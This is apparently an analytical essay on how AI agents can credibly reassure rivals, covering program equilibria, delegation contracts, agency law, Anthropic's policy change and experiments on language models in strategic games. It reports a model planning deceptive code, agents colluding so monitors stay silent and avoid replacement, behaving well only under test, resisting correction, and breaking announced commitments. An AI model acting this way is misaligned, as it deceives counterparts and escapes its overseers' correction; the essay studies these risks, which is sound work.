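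Tennenholtz also proved that programs can sustain any outcome the players' strategies can produce, as long as each player gets at least what it could secure against opponents trying to punish it. Mutual defection also meets that condition, so readable programs make cooperation possible but do not guarantee it.

The exact-copy program is brittle because it compares the text of programs rather than their behaviour. *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016) gives the example of it defecting against a program that differs only in a comment, which doesn't affect what the program does. Rival firms are unlikely to write identical programs by chance, and any update to one would end the cooperation. They could agree on a common file, but unilateral reassurance is meant for agents that have no agreement yet.

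### Programs that look for a proof

A program can instead look for a proof about what the other will do. One such program, DupocBot, cooperates if it finds a proof, up to some maximum length, that its opponent will cooperate with it, and otherwise defects. No opponent can exploit it, provided its logic proves only true statements.

Two DupocBots cooperate with each other if their limit on proof length is large enough, even though each requires proof that the other will cooperate. This follows from Löb's theorem, a result in mathematical logic, which states that if a system can prove "if this claim were provable, it would be true", then it can prove the claim itself. Here, the claim is that both programs cooperate. If it had a short enough proof, both programs would find the proof and cooperate, so the claim would be true. This implication is provable from the two programs' source code, so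 by Löb's theorem the claim is provable too.

Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026), in *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*, analysed an agent that reverses DupocBot's rule by cooperating unless it can prove that the other will defect. DupocBot exploits this agent, and two copies of the agent defect against each other because Löb's theorem here yields a proof of mutual defection. An agent that gives its rival the benefit of the doubt can therefore do worse than one that demands proof of cooperation.

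Duclaux and colleagues had a computer check their proofs, but they note that running such a search would be impractical, so they worked out mathematically what the programs would do.

### Programs that run each other

Oesterheld (2018), in *Robust program equilibrium*, proposed a program that needs neither identical text nor a proof. It works as follows.

1. With a small probability ε, cooperate at once.
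2. Otherwise, run the other program against this one and copy its move.

If both agents use this program, A's copy runs B's, which may run A's again, and so on. Each run has a chance ε of cooperating without running the other program, so the chain eventually ends, and every earlier run copies that cooperation. Without this chance, the two programs would run each other forever.

Suppose A uses the program and an expansionist B submits one that always defects. A cooperates with probability ε and otherwise copies the defection, so B earns 2 × ε + 0 × (1 − ε) = 2ε. If B submits a program that always cooperates, A always cooperates and B earns 1. Defection therefore does not pay when ε is at most 1/2. Mixing does not help B either. If its program cooperates with probability p, A cooperates with probability ε + (1 − ε)p, and B's average payoff works out as

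2ε + (1 − 2ε)p,

which rises with p whenever ε is below 1/2.

Oesterheld compared the program to tit-for-tat, with the simulated run taking the place of the previous round. The limit on ε fits this comparison, because the threat of permanent retaliation in the earlier repeated game deterred B when the chance of another round was above one-half, and here the chance of another simulated round is 1 − ε. The program therefore protects A in a single meeting as repeated play would.

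A smaller ε reduces A's average loss to a constant defector but takes more computation. At ε = 0.05, A loses 0.05 on average, and its decision takes about 20 program runs when B uses the same program. At ε = 0.01, the loss falls to 0.01 and the number of runs rises to 100. That is trivial for a short script but takes a lot of computation if each run calls a large model.

| A's program | What it needs from B | What a constant defector earns | Main weakness |
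|---|---|---|---|
| Exact copy | The program's text | 0 | Any change in the text ends cooperation |
| Proof search | Text that a prover can reason about | 0 | The search is impractical to run |
| Oesterheld's program | A copy that A can run | 2ε | More runs as ε falls |

Simulation is harder to use with more than two agents. Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024), in *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria*, point out that if each program simulates two others with probability 1 − ε each, every run starts 2 − 2ε new ones on average. The runs then multiply without limit unless ε is at least 1/2, the level at which the two-player version stops deterring defection. They solve this by having all the programs read the same random sequence, which determines how deep the simulation goes. For A and its neighbours, the hosting company could publish the sequence.

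### Protection without knowing the type

Oesterheld's program gives an expansionist B no reason to exploit A. Unlike a costly signal, though, it does not show A whether B is expansionist, because both types of B do best by submitting a program that cooperates.

A hardly needs to know whether B is cooperative in the interaction that the program controls. Suppose every possible B either uses Oesterheld's program or always defects, and ε is 0.05. A security-seeking A that uses the program earns 2 against a B that also uses it and −0.05 against a B that always defects. If A always defects, it earns 0.05 and 0 respectively. The program is therefore the better choice when the chance of meeting a cooperative B is above 2.5 per cent, compared with the first section's threshold of 50 per cent for unconditional cooperation. A also avoids the main difficulty in Kydd's model, which was finding a concession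 of exactly the right size.

Knowing B's type still matters for anything the program doesn't control, such as access to A's customer database. A could try to learn B's type by running B's program against one that always cooperates, since only an expansionist agent would want to exploit such a program. But an expansionist B that expected this test could submit a program that passes it, and would lose nothing unless it later met an unconditional cooperator it could have exploited.

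A peaceful designer might also submit a program that fails. *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* (2022) describes a cautious program that cooperates only if it can prove that its opponent would very probably defect against a program that always defects. It therefore defects against programs that always cooperate, although its designer may only want to discourage naivety. B's program is good evidence of what B will do, but weaker evidence of what B's firm wants.

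### Language models as readers and writers of programs

Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, tested whether language models can understand such programs. They gave the models 239 strategies for the repeated prisoner's dilemma and asked whether each strategy would cooperate in all ten rounds against an opponent that always cooperates. The best model, o4-mini, was right about 88 per cent of the time. It still scored 84 per cent after the researchers replaced the names in the code with meaningless strings, so it was not relying only on the names.

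An accuracy of 88 per cent may not be enough for a suspicious agent. The published scores do not separate false positives from false negatives, but suppose both occur at the same rate. If A initially thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that B's program will cooperate, a favourable reading raises that to about 45 per cent, just short of the 50 per cent A needs. The models also did worse on strategies that make random choices, as Oesterheld's program does. Newer models may read code better, but an opponent that wants to mislead them will also have better tools.

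In another experiment, pairs of agents built on the model Kimi-K2 wrote programs to play against each other. Each pairing had ten independent runs of ten stages. At every stage, each agent wrote a new program after seeing the other's previous one, and the programs could read each other's current text while they played. The games were the repeated prisoner's dilemma and the Coin Game, in which players move around a grid and can take a coin that gives them one point and deducts two from the other player.

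Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner told some agents to maximise their score, some to do so cooperatively, and some that they could deceive their opponent where it helped. The deceptive agents did not substantially outscore their opponents. Both they and the pure score-maximisers exploited the cooperative agents, but only moderately. In a simulated population where higher-scoring types spread, the pure score-maximisers took over in the Coin Game. In the prisoner's dilemma, both cooperative and deceptive populations were stable, so readable code did not reliably eliminate deception.

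One deceptive agent, playing the Coin Game against a score-maximiser, planned to predict its opponent's next move and disguise the calculation. Its written plan included a decoy function that looked like a simple rule, bland names for the real calculation, and a comment describing the program as a "slightly improved greedy heuristic". The finished program had the bland names but not the decoy or the comment. A careful reader could still have found the prediction step, so the case is better evidence that a model can plan deceptive code than that it can hide the code's purpose from a competent inspector. The agent had explicit permission to deceive, so the case does not show that models would do so unprompted.

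Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner also tried to fix the brittleness of exact copying. They asked the model DeepSeek-V3 to write programs that cooperate with similar programs, without letting the two program writers coordinate. Over ten runs of 20 rounds, the programs cooperated in 85.5 per cent of moves. After a round of mutual cooperation, they cooperated again 305 times out of 306.

That test had no adversary, however. The instructions suggested methods such as counting how often the words "cooperate" and "defect" appear in the other program. An expansionist B could fill its code with the word "cooperate" and still defect. A would be safer running B's program than counting words in it.

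### Whether the displayed code is the code that runs

Tennenholtz's shared computer guarantees that the programs the players read are the ones that run. A and B have no such guarantee if each runs on its own firm's machines. B could publish a peaceful program and run a different one.

Duclaux and colleagues studied the case where each player can replace its program with one that behaves differently but looks the same to the other player. They proved that the stable outcomes, setting aside random choices between programs, are then exactly those of the original game without readable programs. Two expansionist agents again end up in mutual defection. Two security-seeking agents can still cooperate, but publishing their code adds nothing beyond cheap talk.

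Testing B from outside is only a partial remedy. If A tests B on a set of cases, B can behave well on those and differently on all others. Duclaux and colleagues conclude that tests deter misconduct only if B cannot tell a test from a real interaction.

The hosting company could act as the shared computer, running both decision programs and allowing a scan of the shared servers only when the relevant program approves it. Another option is remote attestation, in which a processor signs a statement identifying the program it has loaded. B would have to trust the maker of the processor, and the signature would not cover a second copy of A running on another machine. Under either method, A's firm might still be able to replace the program after B has inspected it.

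An imperfect check can still deter an agent from displaying a false program. Suppose the check catches a false program with probability v, and A defects whenever it does. An expansionist B that displays a cooperative program but runs a constant defector earns 2(1 − v) on average, compared with 1 for running what it displays. The check therefore has to catch at least half of these swaps. If betrayal were worth 20, as in the example of the upgraded agent, it would have to catch 95 per cent.

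### Rules inside neural networks

Many agents have no decision rule that would be useful to publish. A neural network's behaviour depends on millions or billions of numbers called weights, which Lin, Zhu and colleagues describe in *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) as incomprehensible to other agents. Cooper and colleagues similarly point out that proofs may be impossible to find for a large network.

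Lin and colleagues had language models write each agent's strategy as ordinary code, which other models could then read and respond to. The method worked on simple coordination games and a grid world in which agents gather food together. These tasks reward cooperation, so they provide little evidence about how the method would work when a hostile agent writes the code. Ordinary code is also not always transparent, since no general method can decide what an arbitrary program will do.

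A could combine the two by having a neural network analyse threats and propose scans, and a short published program decide whether each scan may reach the shared servers. B would only need to understand the program. This would reassure B about those servers, but not about anything the network can do without going through the program.

Oesterheld's program doesn't need to understand B, only to run it. But A would need a working copy of B or some way to query it, and B's firm may not want to give a rival either one. The copy would also have to behave as the real B does. If B can tell that it is in a simulation, it can cooperate there and defect in the real interaction.

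### What a reader could exploit

Publishing a rule can also help an attacker. In the Coin Game example, the deceptive agent read its opponent's previous program, noticed that it made no random choices, and wrote a program to predict its exact moves. The danger is greater for a network defender. If A's published program blocks any address that sends 50 unexplained requests in an hour, an intruder can send 49 an hour without being blocked. At that rate, an intruder who needs 2,000 requests to break into a machine would finish in about 41 hours.

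A should therefore publish the rule that decides when it scans and keep its alarms secret. The alarms must not be able to start a scan, or the published rule would no longer describe when A scans. A could also release sensitive details only to a program that releases its own in return. *Commitment games with conditional information disclosure* formalizes this idea, using programs for both commitment and disclosure. Even a fair exchange would leave A worse off if B is planning an attack.

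Duclaux and colleagues examined how much an agent has to reveal. In their model, a program receives only a signal about which of eight known programs it faces. It cooperates if it assigns a high enough probability to facing one it would cooperate with. They measured transparency as the share of uncertainty about the opponent's identity that the signal removes. With a required probability of 0.8 and a signal based on how the programs behave, every simulated population ended in mutual defection at a transparency of 0.47 and in full cooperation at 0.48. When the required probability was 0.5, a transparency of 0.14 was enough, but programs that required certainty needed full transparency.

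A might therefore reassure a moderately cautious B without revealing everything. The exact thresholds are not a guide to real networks, where B does not have a short list of the programs A might be using. But the sharp jump suggests that a small cut in disclosure could end cooperation completely.

### When cooperation is collusion

Duclaux and colleagues see the cooperation in these experiments as a warning, because some safety methods rely on AI systems to criticise or monitor one another and fail if the systems cooperate against the people who set them up. If readable rules help agents trust each other, they may also help them collude. The experiments used small, hand-picked programs in a prisoner's dilemma, so they do not show that current language models would behave this way.

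A and B could face the same temptation. Suppose each firm replaces its agent if others report too many faults in it. Both agents would last longer if neither reported the other's mistakes, and readable rules would let each confirm that the other will stay silent. The firms can reduce this risk by letting each agent read only the other's rules for scanning, not its rules for reporting faults.

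## Whether an agent's signal binds those who can retrain it

B can read A's decision rule, test it on a thousand cases and find it peaceful in all of them, but this is evidence only about the current version of A. A's firm can retrain or replace A overnight without telling B. So B also needs to know how far a signal from A commits A's firm.

### Sending a delegate as a commitment

Economists have studied a similar question about human representatives. Thomas Schelling argued in 1960 that a contract with a third party can work as a commitment, because it changes what the signer will later want to do. Koçkesen and Ok (2002), in *Strategic Delegation By Unobservable Incentive Contracts*, illustrate the idea with a bargaining game. A proposer can make a low offer, which gives him $5 and the responder $1, or a high offer, which reverses those amounts. If the responder rejects the offer, both get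 nothing. A responder who bargains for himself prefers $1 to nothing, so the proposer makes the low offer. Now suppose the responder sends a delegate who earns a fee only by rejecting a low offer or accepting a high one. If the proposer can see this contract, he makes the high offer.

Rivals usually cannot see such contracts. Katz (1991), in *Game-Playing Agents*, found that secret contracts leave the Nash equilibrium outcomes of a game unchanged. (In a Nash equilibrium, neither side would gain by changing only its own strategy.) His result holds only if everyone knows that some contract solves the ordinary problems of motivating a delegate, and that the principal and the delegate have the same preferences over income and effort. Katz thought these conditions typically fail. Terms a principal writes for ordinary reasons, such as sharing risk, may then commit the delegate as a side effect.

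Koçkesen and Ok found that secret contracts can matter even without such side effects, if the players move in turn and the rival can see that it faces a delegate. Their bargaining game has two Nash outcomes, one with a low offer and the other with a high offer. The high offer depends on a threat to reject a low one, which a suitably paid delegate would carry out but a responder bargaining for himself would not. The proposer can reason that nobody would pay a delegate just to accept low offers. He should make the high offer unless he thinks the delegate is at least 20% likely to accept $1.

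That result assumes that the responder and the delegate cannot change their contract once bargaining starts. *Strategic Effects of Incomplete and Renegotiation-Proof Contracts* (Gerratana and Koçkesen, 2009) drops this assumption. If both parties to the contract can see the offer, the threat fails, because after a low offer they would both gain by cancelling the contract and sharing the $1.

The threat can survive renegotiation if one party to the contract cannot see the offer. Suppose the responder bargains for himself but has promised to pay an outsider $1 if he accepts any offer. After a low offer, accepting would earn him nothing, so he is willing to reject. He would like to pay the outsider 50 cents to waive the promise. But the outsider can't tell whether the offer was low, and he would receive the full dollar after a high one, so he suspects a trick and refuses. Gerratana and Koçkesen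 also give a game in which renegotiation destroys the commitment even when the outsider can't see the offer.

### Why secret instructions cannot reassure

These examples all involve threats, which never have to be carried out if they succeed, whereas a promise of restraint has to be kept every time. Gerratana and Koçkesen point out that a contract can make someone act against the signers' joint interest only in situations that do not arise in equilibrium. Otherwise, the signers would do better with a different contract.

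Reassurance is harder when a firm can secretly change its agent's instructions. Suppose B decides first whether to leave the shared servers alone, and A then responds. With the payoffs from the first section, an expansionist firm wants its agent A to probe after B has held back, because the firm then earns 2 instead of 1. B expects this, so it probes too, and both get 0. If the firm could visibly and permanently instruct A to match whatever B does, a security-seeking B would hold back, and the firm would earn 1. But if the instructions are secret, the firm gains by switching them to "probe", so B expects the switch and probes.

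A security-seeking firm has no such temptation, but secret instructions do not help B find out which kind of firm it faces.

### Prompts, weights and replacements

An AI agent's nearest equivalent to a contract is its prompt (the written instructions it receives) combined with its weights and permissions. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) borrows the term "zone of indifference" from management theory for the range of orders that a subordinate carries out without question. According to the paper, safety training and system instructions determine this range in current AI systems. An order to resume scanning is routine for a network-defence agent, so A would obey it without question.

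In the economic models, renegotiating a human delegate's contract requires the consent of both parties, and the outsider in the bargaining example protected the threat by refusing. A's firm, however, can change A's prompt without anyone's consent. An ordinary AI agent therefore commits its principal even less than a renegotiable contract does.

Training a promise into A's weights makes it only slightly harder to remove than a line in a prompt. Patell and Guest warn that anyone with access to a model's weights can cheaply undo the training that makes it refuse requests. They cite research in which a light form of retraining efficiently removed the safety training of a large Llama 2 model, and other work that traced refusal to a single direction in a model's internal activity. Even if B tested A thoroughly and saw it refuse every order to break in, B would still have to establish that the firm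 had not altered A since the test.

A new agent may also replace A. Patell and Guest call this the succession problem, and it is harder when AI systems help build later ones. They consider a rule of inheritance, under which each system helps build the next only if the next carries the same guarantee. They expect this to be extremely difficult because developers cannot yet reliably steer the behaviour of one generation. The rule would also leave a gap in A's case, because A's firm could buy A's successor from a supplier without A's help. If A runs on a supplier's model, the supplier might change A's behaviour without the firm's knowledge.

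### The type shift problem

Models of costly signals usually assume that a sender's type stays fixed. Patell and Guest call the failure of this assumption the type shift problem. Jervis pointed out that leaders can be replaced or change their minds. A rival may also expect overwhelming power to make any leader more aggressive.

In their formal appendix, a restrained state turns aggressive with probability p after sending its signal. Its rival would lose c by starting a conflict now, and V if it waited and the state then attacked. Waiting therefore costs the rival pV on average, and it will wait only if

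p ≤ c / V.

In the earlier example of A's upgrade, c was 1 and V was 20, so B can tolerate at most a 5 per cent chance that A will turn expansionist, even with proof that A is peaceful today.

Each update to A could change its type. Suppose each update has a 2 per cent chance of making a peaceful A expansionist, and that nothing changes it back. If B is certain that A is peaceful now, it should be 96 per cent sure after two updates and 94 per cent sure after three, which is no longer enough. The proof therefore lasts until the third week if A's firm updates A weekly, and until the third year if the updates are yearly. This gives a firm that wants B's trust a reason to update A less often.

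The appendix applies its formula to a sender that has tied its hands, which seems too pessimistic. In that model, the penalty for attacking is already at least as large as an aggressive state's gain, so a state that turned aggressive would still have no reason to attack. The new type would be dangerous only if it stood to gain more than the penalty. With the earlier penalty of 20 for a break-in worth 20, B is safe even if retraining makes A expansionist, but not if the new A could gain 50.

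Penalties that deter every type of agent are more reliable after retraining than evidence of good character, because an audit, a clean record or a revealing concession is evidence only about the version of A it came from.

### An agent that refuses to be changed

Agent A's signals would be more convincing if it resisted any attempt to remove its promise. But Patell and Guest note that many people think reducing the risk of accidents requires the ability to modify an AI system's goals. A technique for making good principles permanent in an AI system could also make bad ones permanent.

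Suppose A mistakes a supplier's backup traffic for an attack and blocks it. A's firm needs to correct A at once. If A resists changes in order to keep its promise to B, it may also resist this correction. B should be wary of such an agent too, because resistance protects whatever aims A has. If B is 90 per cent sure that A is peaceful, then by B's estimate there is a 10 per cent chance that a permanent lock would preserve aims that are not peaceful.

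A's firm can avoid much of this conflict by keeping A's permissions fixed and leaving A itself open to correction. If the hosting company controls A's access to the shared servers, the firm can retrain A freely without increasing what A can do there. The restriction can also apply only to widening A's access, which would require a delay or someone else's consent. The firm could still narrow that access or shut A down immediately, and B has little reason to object to a shutdown.

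A could also question an order without resisting correction. Tomašev and colleagues propose that agents should recognise when a technically permitted request is doubtful enough to challenge or refer to a person. If somebody orders A to probe a server during an announced pause, A could ask a named manager at its firm to confirm. The firm would remain in control, but a careless engineer or an intruder with a stolen password could not break the promise alone.

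### What the law would hold the firm to

If A tells B that it will leave a server alone for a week, B may want to know whether a court would hold A's firm to that. American common law starts with agency. The Restatement (Third) of Agency, an influential summary of the law, defines agency as a relationship between two persons in which one, the principal, agrees that the other will act on its behalf and "subject to the principal's control", and the other consents.

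*Governing AI Agents* (Kolt 2025) uses agency law and the economics of delegation to analyse problems with AI agents, including what they are authorised to do and whether they are loyal. The legal definition of agency does not literally fit A, since software is not a legal person and cannot give legal consent. The definition also includes the principal's control over the agent, so agency law gives B no reason to expect that A's firm will leave A unchanged.

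Legal scholars have debated since the 1990s whether computers can make binding contracts. Almost every American state has adopted the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, under which electronic agents can form a contract even if no person reviewed their actions. So if A and B exchange promises, their firms may have a contract.

A GRIT announcement is legally weaker than an exchange of promises. Common-law courts usually enforce a promise as a contract only if the other side gives something in return, and Osgood's initiator deliberately avoids demanding a specific return. B might still have a claim if it reasonably relied on A's announcement and suffered a loss, but such a claim is less certain. The two firms could sign a short contract with a token payment, though A's step would then no longer be unilateral.

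A Canadian ruling suggests that a firm cannot easily disown what its software tells people. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the airline's chatbot wrongly told a customer that he could claim a bereavement discount after travelling. A small-claims tribunal in British Columbia held the airline responsible for negligent misrepresentation and rejected the idea that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. The decision does not bind other courts. It also concerned a misstatement of an existing policy to a consumer, which raises different questions from a promise A makes to a rival firm about its own future conduct.

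B must also consider whether A had authority to make the promise. Kolt gives the example of a user who tells an agent to turn $100,000 into $1 million on a retail website, and asks what unstated limits apply. Similarly, an instruction to keep the network safe does not specify whether A may promise a rival that it will stop scanning. A human agent's promise can bind the principal if the principal gave the other side reason to believe the agent had authority. A's firm could remove the doubt by publishing a list of the promises A may make.

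Even a binding promise gives B only a claim for compensation after a breach. Kolt argues that monitoring and enforcement may work poorly for agents that make uninterpretable decisions at great speed and scale, and he calls for new technical and legal infrastructure. A's firm still risks liability, and retraining A does not cancel it.

### Anthropic drops its implied pledge to pause

Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, published in September 2023, tied stricter safeguards to more capable models and implied that the company would pause development if it could not keep the risks acceptable. Version 3.0 dropped that implied pledge and took effect on 24 February 2026, the day Anthropic announced it. The case involved a company and the public, not two software agents, but it shows how a principal can withdraw a promise without anyone else's consent.

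Anthropic (2026) gave several reasons. The policy's capability thresholds were much more ambiguous than it had expected. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the tests did not show that the risk was high either. Governments had also moved slowly on AI safety and prioritised competitiveness. Finally, a single company might be unable to provide the strongest safeguards. Anthropic cited a report in which the research organisation RAND described its own highest standard of security for model weights as "currently not possible".

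Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, report two further arguments from the company. The first is that if Anthropic slowed down alone, less responsible developers could take the lead. The second is that the old policy discouraged Anthropic from declaring that a model had crossed a threshold, because doing so could trigger very costly safeguards or a pause.

The pledge always had exceptions. According to Williams and Freund, the first version allowed Anthropic to loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency" caused by a reckless competitor. The second version broadened this to any competitor about to pass a threshold without equivalent safeguards. The exception was in a footnote, and many people understood the pledge as binding. Some lost trust in the company when it changed the policy.

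Williams and Freund, who work on AI governance at GovAI, were at first rather negative about the change. They thought it made Anthropic more likely to release models with unacceptable risks. They argued that a pause would have been a credible signal that the company considered the danger serious, and that a report admitting high risk while justifying a release would not have the same effect. They also worried that other companies would weaken their commitments without offering anything in return.

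Williams and Freund's view later became more positive. They had already doubted that Anthropic would pause, and they thought it better for the company to be honest about constraints than to keep a commitment it would not follow. Anthropic also kept its existing safeguards and promised a public report on the risks of its models every three to six months. Williams and Freund welcomed this but noted that the reports would still rely largely on the company's own judgement.

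Anthropic said openly that it was changing the policy before its models reached the higher levels. A commitment is easiest to withdraw at that stage, and nobody can then learn whether the company would have kept it. Anthropic attributed the change to evidence, politics and competition, so it did not require a shift in the company's aims. A's firm could similarly abandon a promise to B because a third firm had started scanning. B should therefore look for exceptions in any promise from A and find out who decides when they apply.

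Anthropic did leave a public record of its changes. The changelog in its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) lists four more versions between April and 8 July 2026, and Anthropic published marked-up comparisons with several of them. The number of versions doesn't show how much the policy changed, but outsiders can check that. B would normally have no such record of changes to A's prompt.

### Who has to act to undo the promise

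The remedies below differ mainly in who can end A's restraint and what it would cost them.

| Remedy | Who can end A's restraint | What it costs them | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| A stake owned by A's firm | The firm alone | The stake, if somebody proves a breach | The prize may be larger than the stake |
| Notice before changes | The firm alone, after a delay | Time, and the advantage of surprise | The firm may make a change without notice |
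| Custody of permissions by the hosting company | The firm and the hosting company together | The firm has to persuade the company | The company may be careless or take the firm's side |
| Attested versions | The firm alone | B learns of the change | B may not know what the new version will do |
| Short commitments that A renews | Nobody has to act, because they expire | Nothing | The firm can simply wait for the end |

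A stake works best against retraining, because the firm owns it and can lose it whichever version of A is running. The firm also has a reason to test a supplier's updates before installing them, since it loses the stake if an update makes A break in.

Notice periods let B wait to respond until it has a reason to. Suppose there is a 20 per cent chance that A's firm will make A expansionist. Without notice, B expects to lose 0.2 × 20 = 4 by waiting, far more than the 1 it would lose by getting A expelled now. Now suppose the firm announces 79 per cent of such changes early enough for B to get A expelled before they take effect. B then expects to lose 0.84 from surprise break-ins and about 0.16 from expulsions. The total is just under 1, so waiting is slightly better than getting A expelled now.

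An expansionist firm would not give notice voluntarily, so the hosting company would have to enforce the delay by holding A's permissions and widening them only after, say, ten days. A lock inside A's own firm would be weaker. Patell and Guest mention the locks that stop individuals from firing nuclear weapons without authorisation but do not constrain the military as a whole. Similarly, a rule that two engineers must approve every change to A would protect B from a rogue employee but not from the firm.

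The custodian also needs a reason to refuse changes. In Gerratana and Koçkesen's model, a partner who can see everything will agree to any change that benefits both parties to the contract. The hosting company is a better custodian than a consultant hired by A's firm, because B is also the hosting company's customer and would probably leave after a betrayal.

With attestation, B can detect when its old evidence about A is out of date, so it need not guess how often A's firm updates A. Attestation does not prevent the firm from changing A. If the new version differs only in how it reads log files, the firm can show B the difference. A retrained neural network is harder to compare with the old one, so B may have to test it from the beginning.

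With a short commitment, B doesn't have to predict as far ahead. If the chance of a harmful change is 1 per cent a week, a one-week promise is well within B's limit of 5 per cent, but a one-year promise carries a risk of about 41 per cent. Patell and Guest write that a rival state may need reassurance only until the strategic situation changes, and that regular diplomatic contact can provide fresh evidence that a state's aims have not shifted.

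Repeating the same promise every week is still cheap talk, so each renewal should come with new evidence, such as a recent test or a current attestation. A should also renew several days before the old promise ends, so that B can treat a missing renewal as notice and prepare.

All the remedies that slow change can hurt A's firm in an emergency. If a new weakness appears on a shared server, A may need to scan the server the same day. The firm could then ask the hosting company to run the scan and share the results with both firms, while A's access stays restricted.

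## How language-model agents send and read reassuring moves

If A and B run on language models, the value of their reassurances depends partly on tendencies the models acquired in training. Researchers have begun to measure how often a model does what it announced and how much another agent's messages change its choices. Nearly all of this work uses messages that the sender loses nothing by sending, so it is evidence about cheap talk rather than costly signals.

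### Models that break their announcements

Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise*, tested nine models on six one-shot games with three to five players. Each model read the rules, its own public announcement and the other players' announcements, and then chose in private. The researchers ran each case five times and used the most common answer. On average, the models departed from their announcements in 56.6 per cent of cases.

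That figure overstates the danger to an agent like A, because many departures from an announced move hurt nobody. In one game, players enjoy a bar only if fewer than half of them go, so a player that announced it would go has good reason to stay home if all the others are going. Models took 72.9 per cent of opportunities to gain without harming the group, but only 38.4 per cent of opportunities to gain at the group's expense.

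The Public Goods game comes closest to a situation where one agent can exploit another's restraint. Each player has five tokens and announces how many it will put into a pool, which grows by half before the players share it equally. With three players, each contributed token returns only half a token to the player who gave it, so a player always ends up with more by keeping it.

| Model | Broke its announcement, all six games | Gave less than announced, Public Goods with three players |
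|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 68% | 83% |
| GPT-5 | 64% | 83% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 57% | 42% |
| DeepSeek-v3.2 | 54% | 36% |
| Qwen3-30B | 29% | 0% |

The announcements seem to have been spread evenly from zero to five tokens. If so, one in six was for zero tokens, and an agent could give less than it had announced at most 83 per cent of the time. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Flash did so almost every time they could, and Qwen3-30B never did. A would therefore learn more from B's promise if it knew which model B runs on.

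A cannot use these rates to estimate how often a network-defence agent would break its word. The prompt told every model to maximise its own payout, which in Public Goods effectively gave it an expansionist agent's payoffs. Game theory predicts that such an agent will break a promise that it gave up nothing to make. The games also had only one round, so breaking a promise had no later consequences.

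The researchers wrote the announcements themselves so that every model would face the same choices. They argue that a model that breaks an assigned promise would probably break its own too. But an agent that chooses its own words could announce only what it already intends to do.

Results from another of the six games, Weakest Link, suggest that models take other players' announcements seriously. Everyone's reward depends on the lowest effort in the group, and effort above that level is wasted. A player that always matched the lowest effort the others had announced would change its announced effort five times in six. GPT-5 did so at about the same rate, in 83 per cent of cases, always to its own benefit and never lowering the group's minimum. It behaved as though the others would keep their word. Such trust is sensible when everybody gains from coordinating, but A should not assume that B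 will keep a promise to leave a server alone.

Shi and colleagues also had GPT-5.1 grade the reasoning behind 20,428 broken announcements. For most models, most of that reasoning showed little or no sign that the model recognized it was breaking a promise. The prompt asked for only brief reasoning, so a missing mention is weak evidence about how the model reached its choice. Even so, B may find no sign of a planned betrayal in A's written reasoning.

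### Signals in a simulated nuclear crisis

Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play games as the leaders of two nuclear powers. Each pair of models met six times and each model played itself once, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns. On every turn, each model declared a signal and chose an action, which could differ from the signal. The 30 possible actions ranged from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war.

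Actions matched signals about 70 per cent of the time. Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-5.2 matched 72 to 75 per cent of the time, and Gemini 3 Flash 50 per cent. The distribution of mismatches matters more to A than the average. At low levels of escalation, Claude did what it had signalled 84 per cent of the time. It went further than its signal 70 per cent of the time at middle levels and 60 per cent at high levels.

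Claude chose its signal and action in the same phase of a turn, so it was not reacting to news that arrived between them. The simulation sometimes raised a nuclear-level action by accident, but the probability was only 5 to 15 per cent, too low to explain the gap between signal and action. Dishonesty at this level is the most damaging kind for GRIT. If B behaved as Claude did, it would answer A's steps of 0.1 and 0.2 accurately but not the step of 0.8.

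GPT-5.2 had the opposite problem. In open-ended games it signalled and practised restraint, and the other models came to believe it. They rated its resolve "highly credible" in 51 per cent of assessments, the highest share of the three models, and escalated against it. It lost all four of its open-ended games against them. A can therefore be worse off when B knows it is peaceful, if B is expansionist and A has no reserve that B expects it to use.

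GPT-5.2 won six of its eight games with deadlines. In one, it often did less than it threatened for 18 turns, then signalled a large nuclear campaign and launched one. An accident turned the attack into all-out war. Gemini had predicted a conventional attack. Payne thinks GPT-5.2 exploited its reputation for restraint but leaves open whether it planned to. The games with deadlines also used different scenarios, so other features of the scenarios may have contributed. Even so, A should not assume that B will keep behaving as it did in an open-ended relationship once B's firm gives it a deadline.

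No model chose any of the eight options that conceded something to the opponent, which ranged from a minimal concession to surrender. The most accommodating action any of them took was to return to the starting position, which made up 6.9 per cent of choices. Payne suggests that training may have made it hard for the models to concede, or that they treated any concession as ruinous to their reputation.

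A simpler explanation is that the rules punished concessions. The side that took the more aggressive action gained territory in proportion to the gap between the two actions, so even a small concession meant losing more territory. A large enough lead ended the game. One side's gain was always the other's loss, so neither could benefit from mutual restraint, as security-seeking agents can. The prompts added pressure by giving one side a risk-tolerant leader and, in some scenarios, a warning that the opportunity might not return.

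The signals in Payne's simulation could not reassure the opponent about the turn they concerned, because the opponent saw them only afterwards. To test Osgood's advance announcements, the simulation would have to show the opponent each signal before the action and let both sides gain from restraint.

In one game, two copies of GPT-5.2 played 40 turns without either going beyond nuclear signalling, although one of them was slowly losing territory. Two copies of Claude, which also found each other credible, reached nuclear use on turn 4, and one had won by turn 7. Being able to predict a rival therefore does not guarantee peace. But each model played itself only once, and 21 games are too few to estimate any of these rates precisely.

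### How messages change the receiver's play

Lorè, Zhu and Heydari (2026), in *Cheap Talk Stabilizes Strategic Interaction in LLM Agents*, tested whether costless messages make play steadier. Four open-weight models of 7 to 9 billion parameters (Qwen 2.5, Falcon 3, Granite 3.3 and Gemma 2) each played against a copy of itself in four games, including the prisoner's dilemma and the stag hunt. Each game lasted ten rounds, but the agents did not know when it would end. The researchers ran 19,200 games in six settings, half of them with a one-sentence message before each move.

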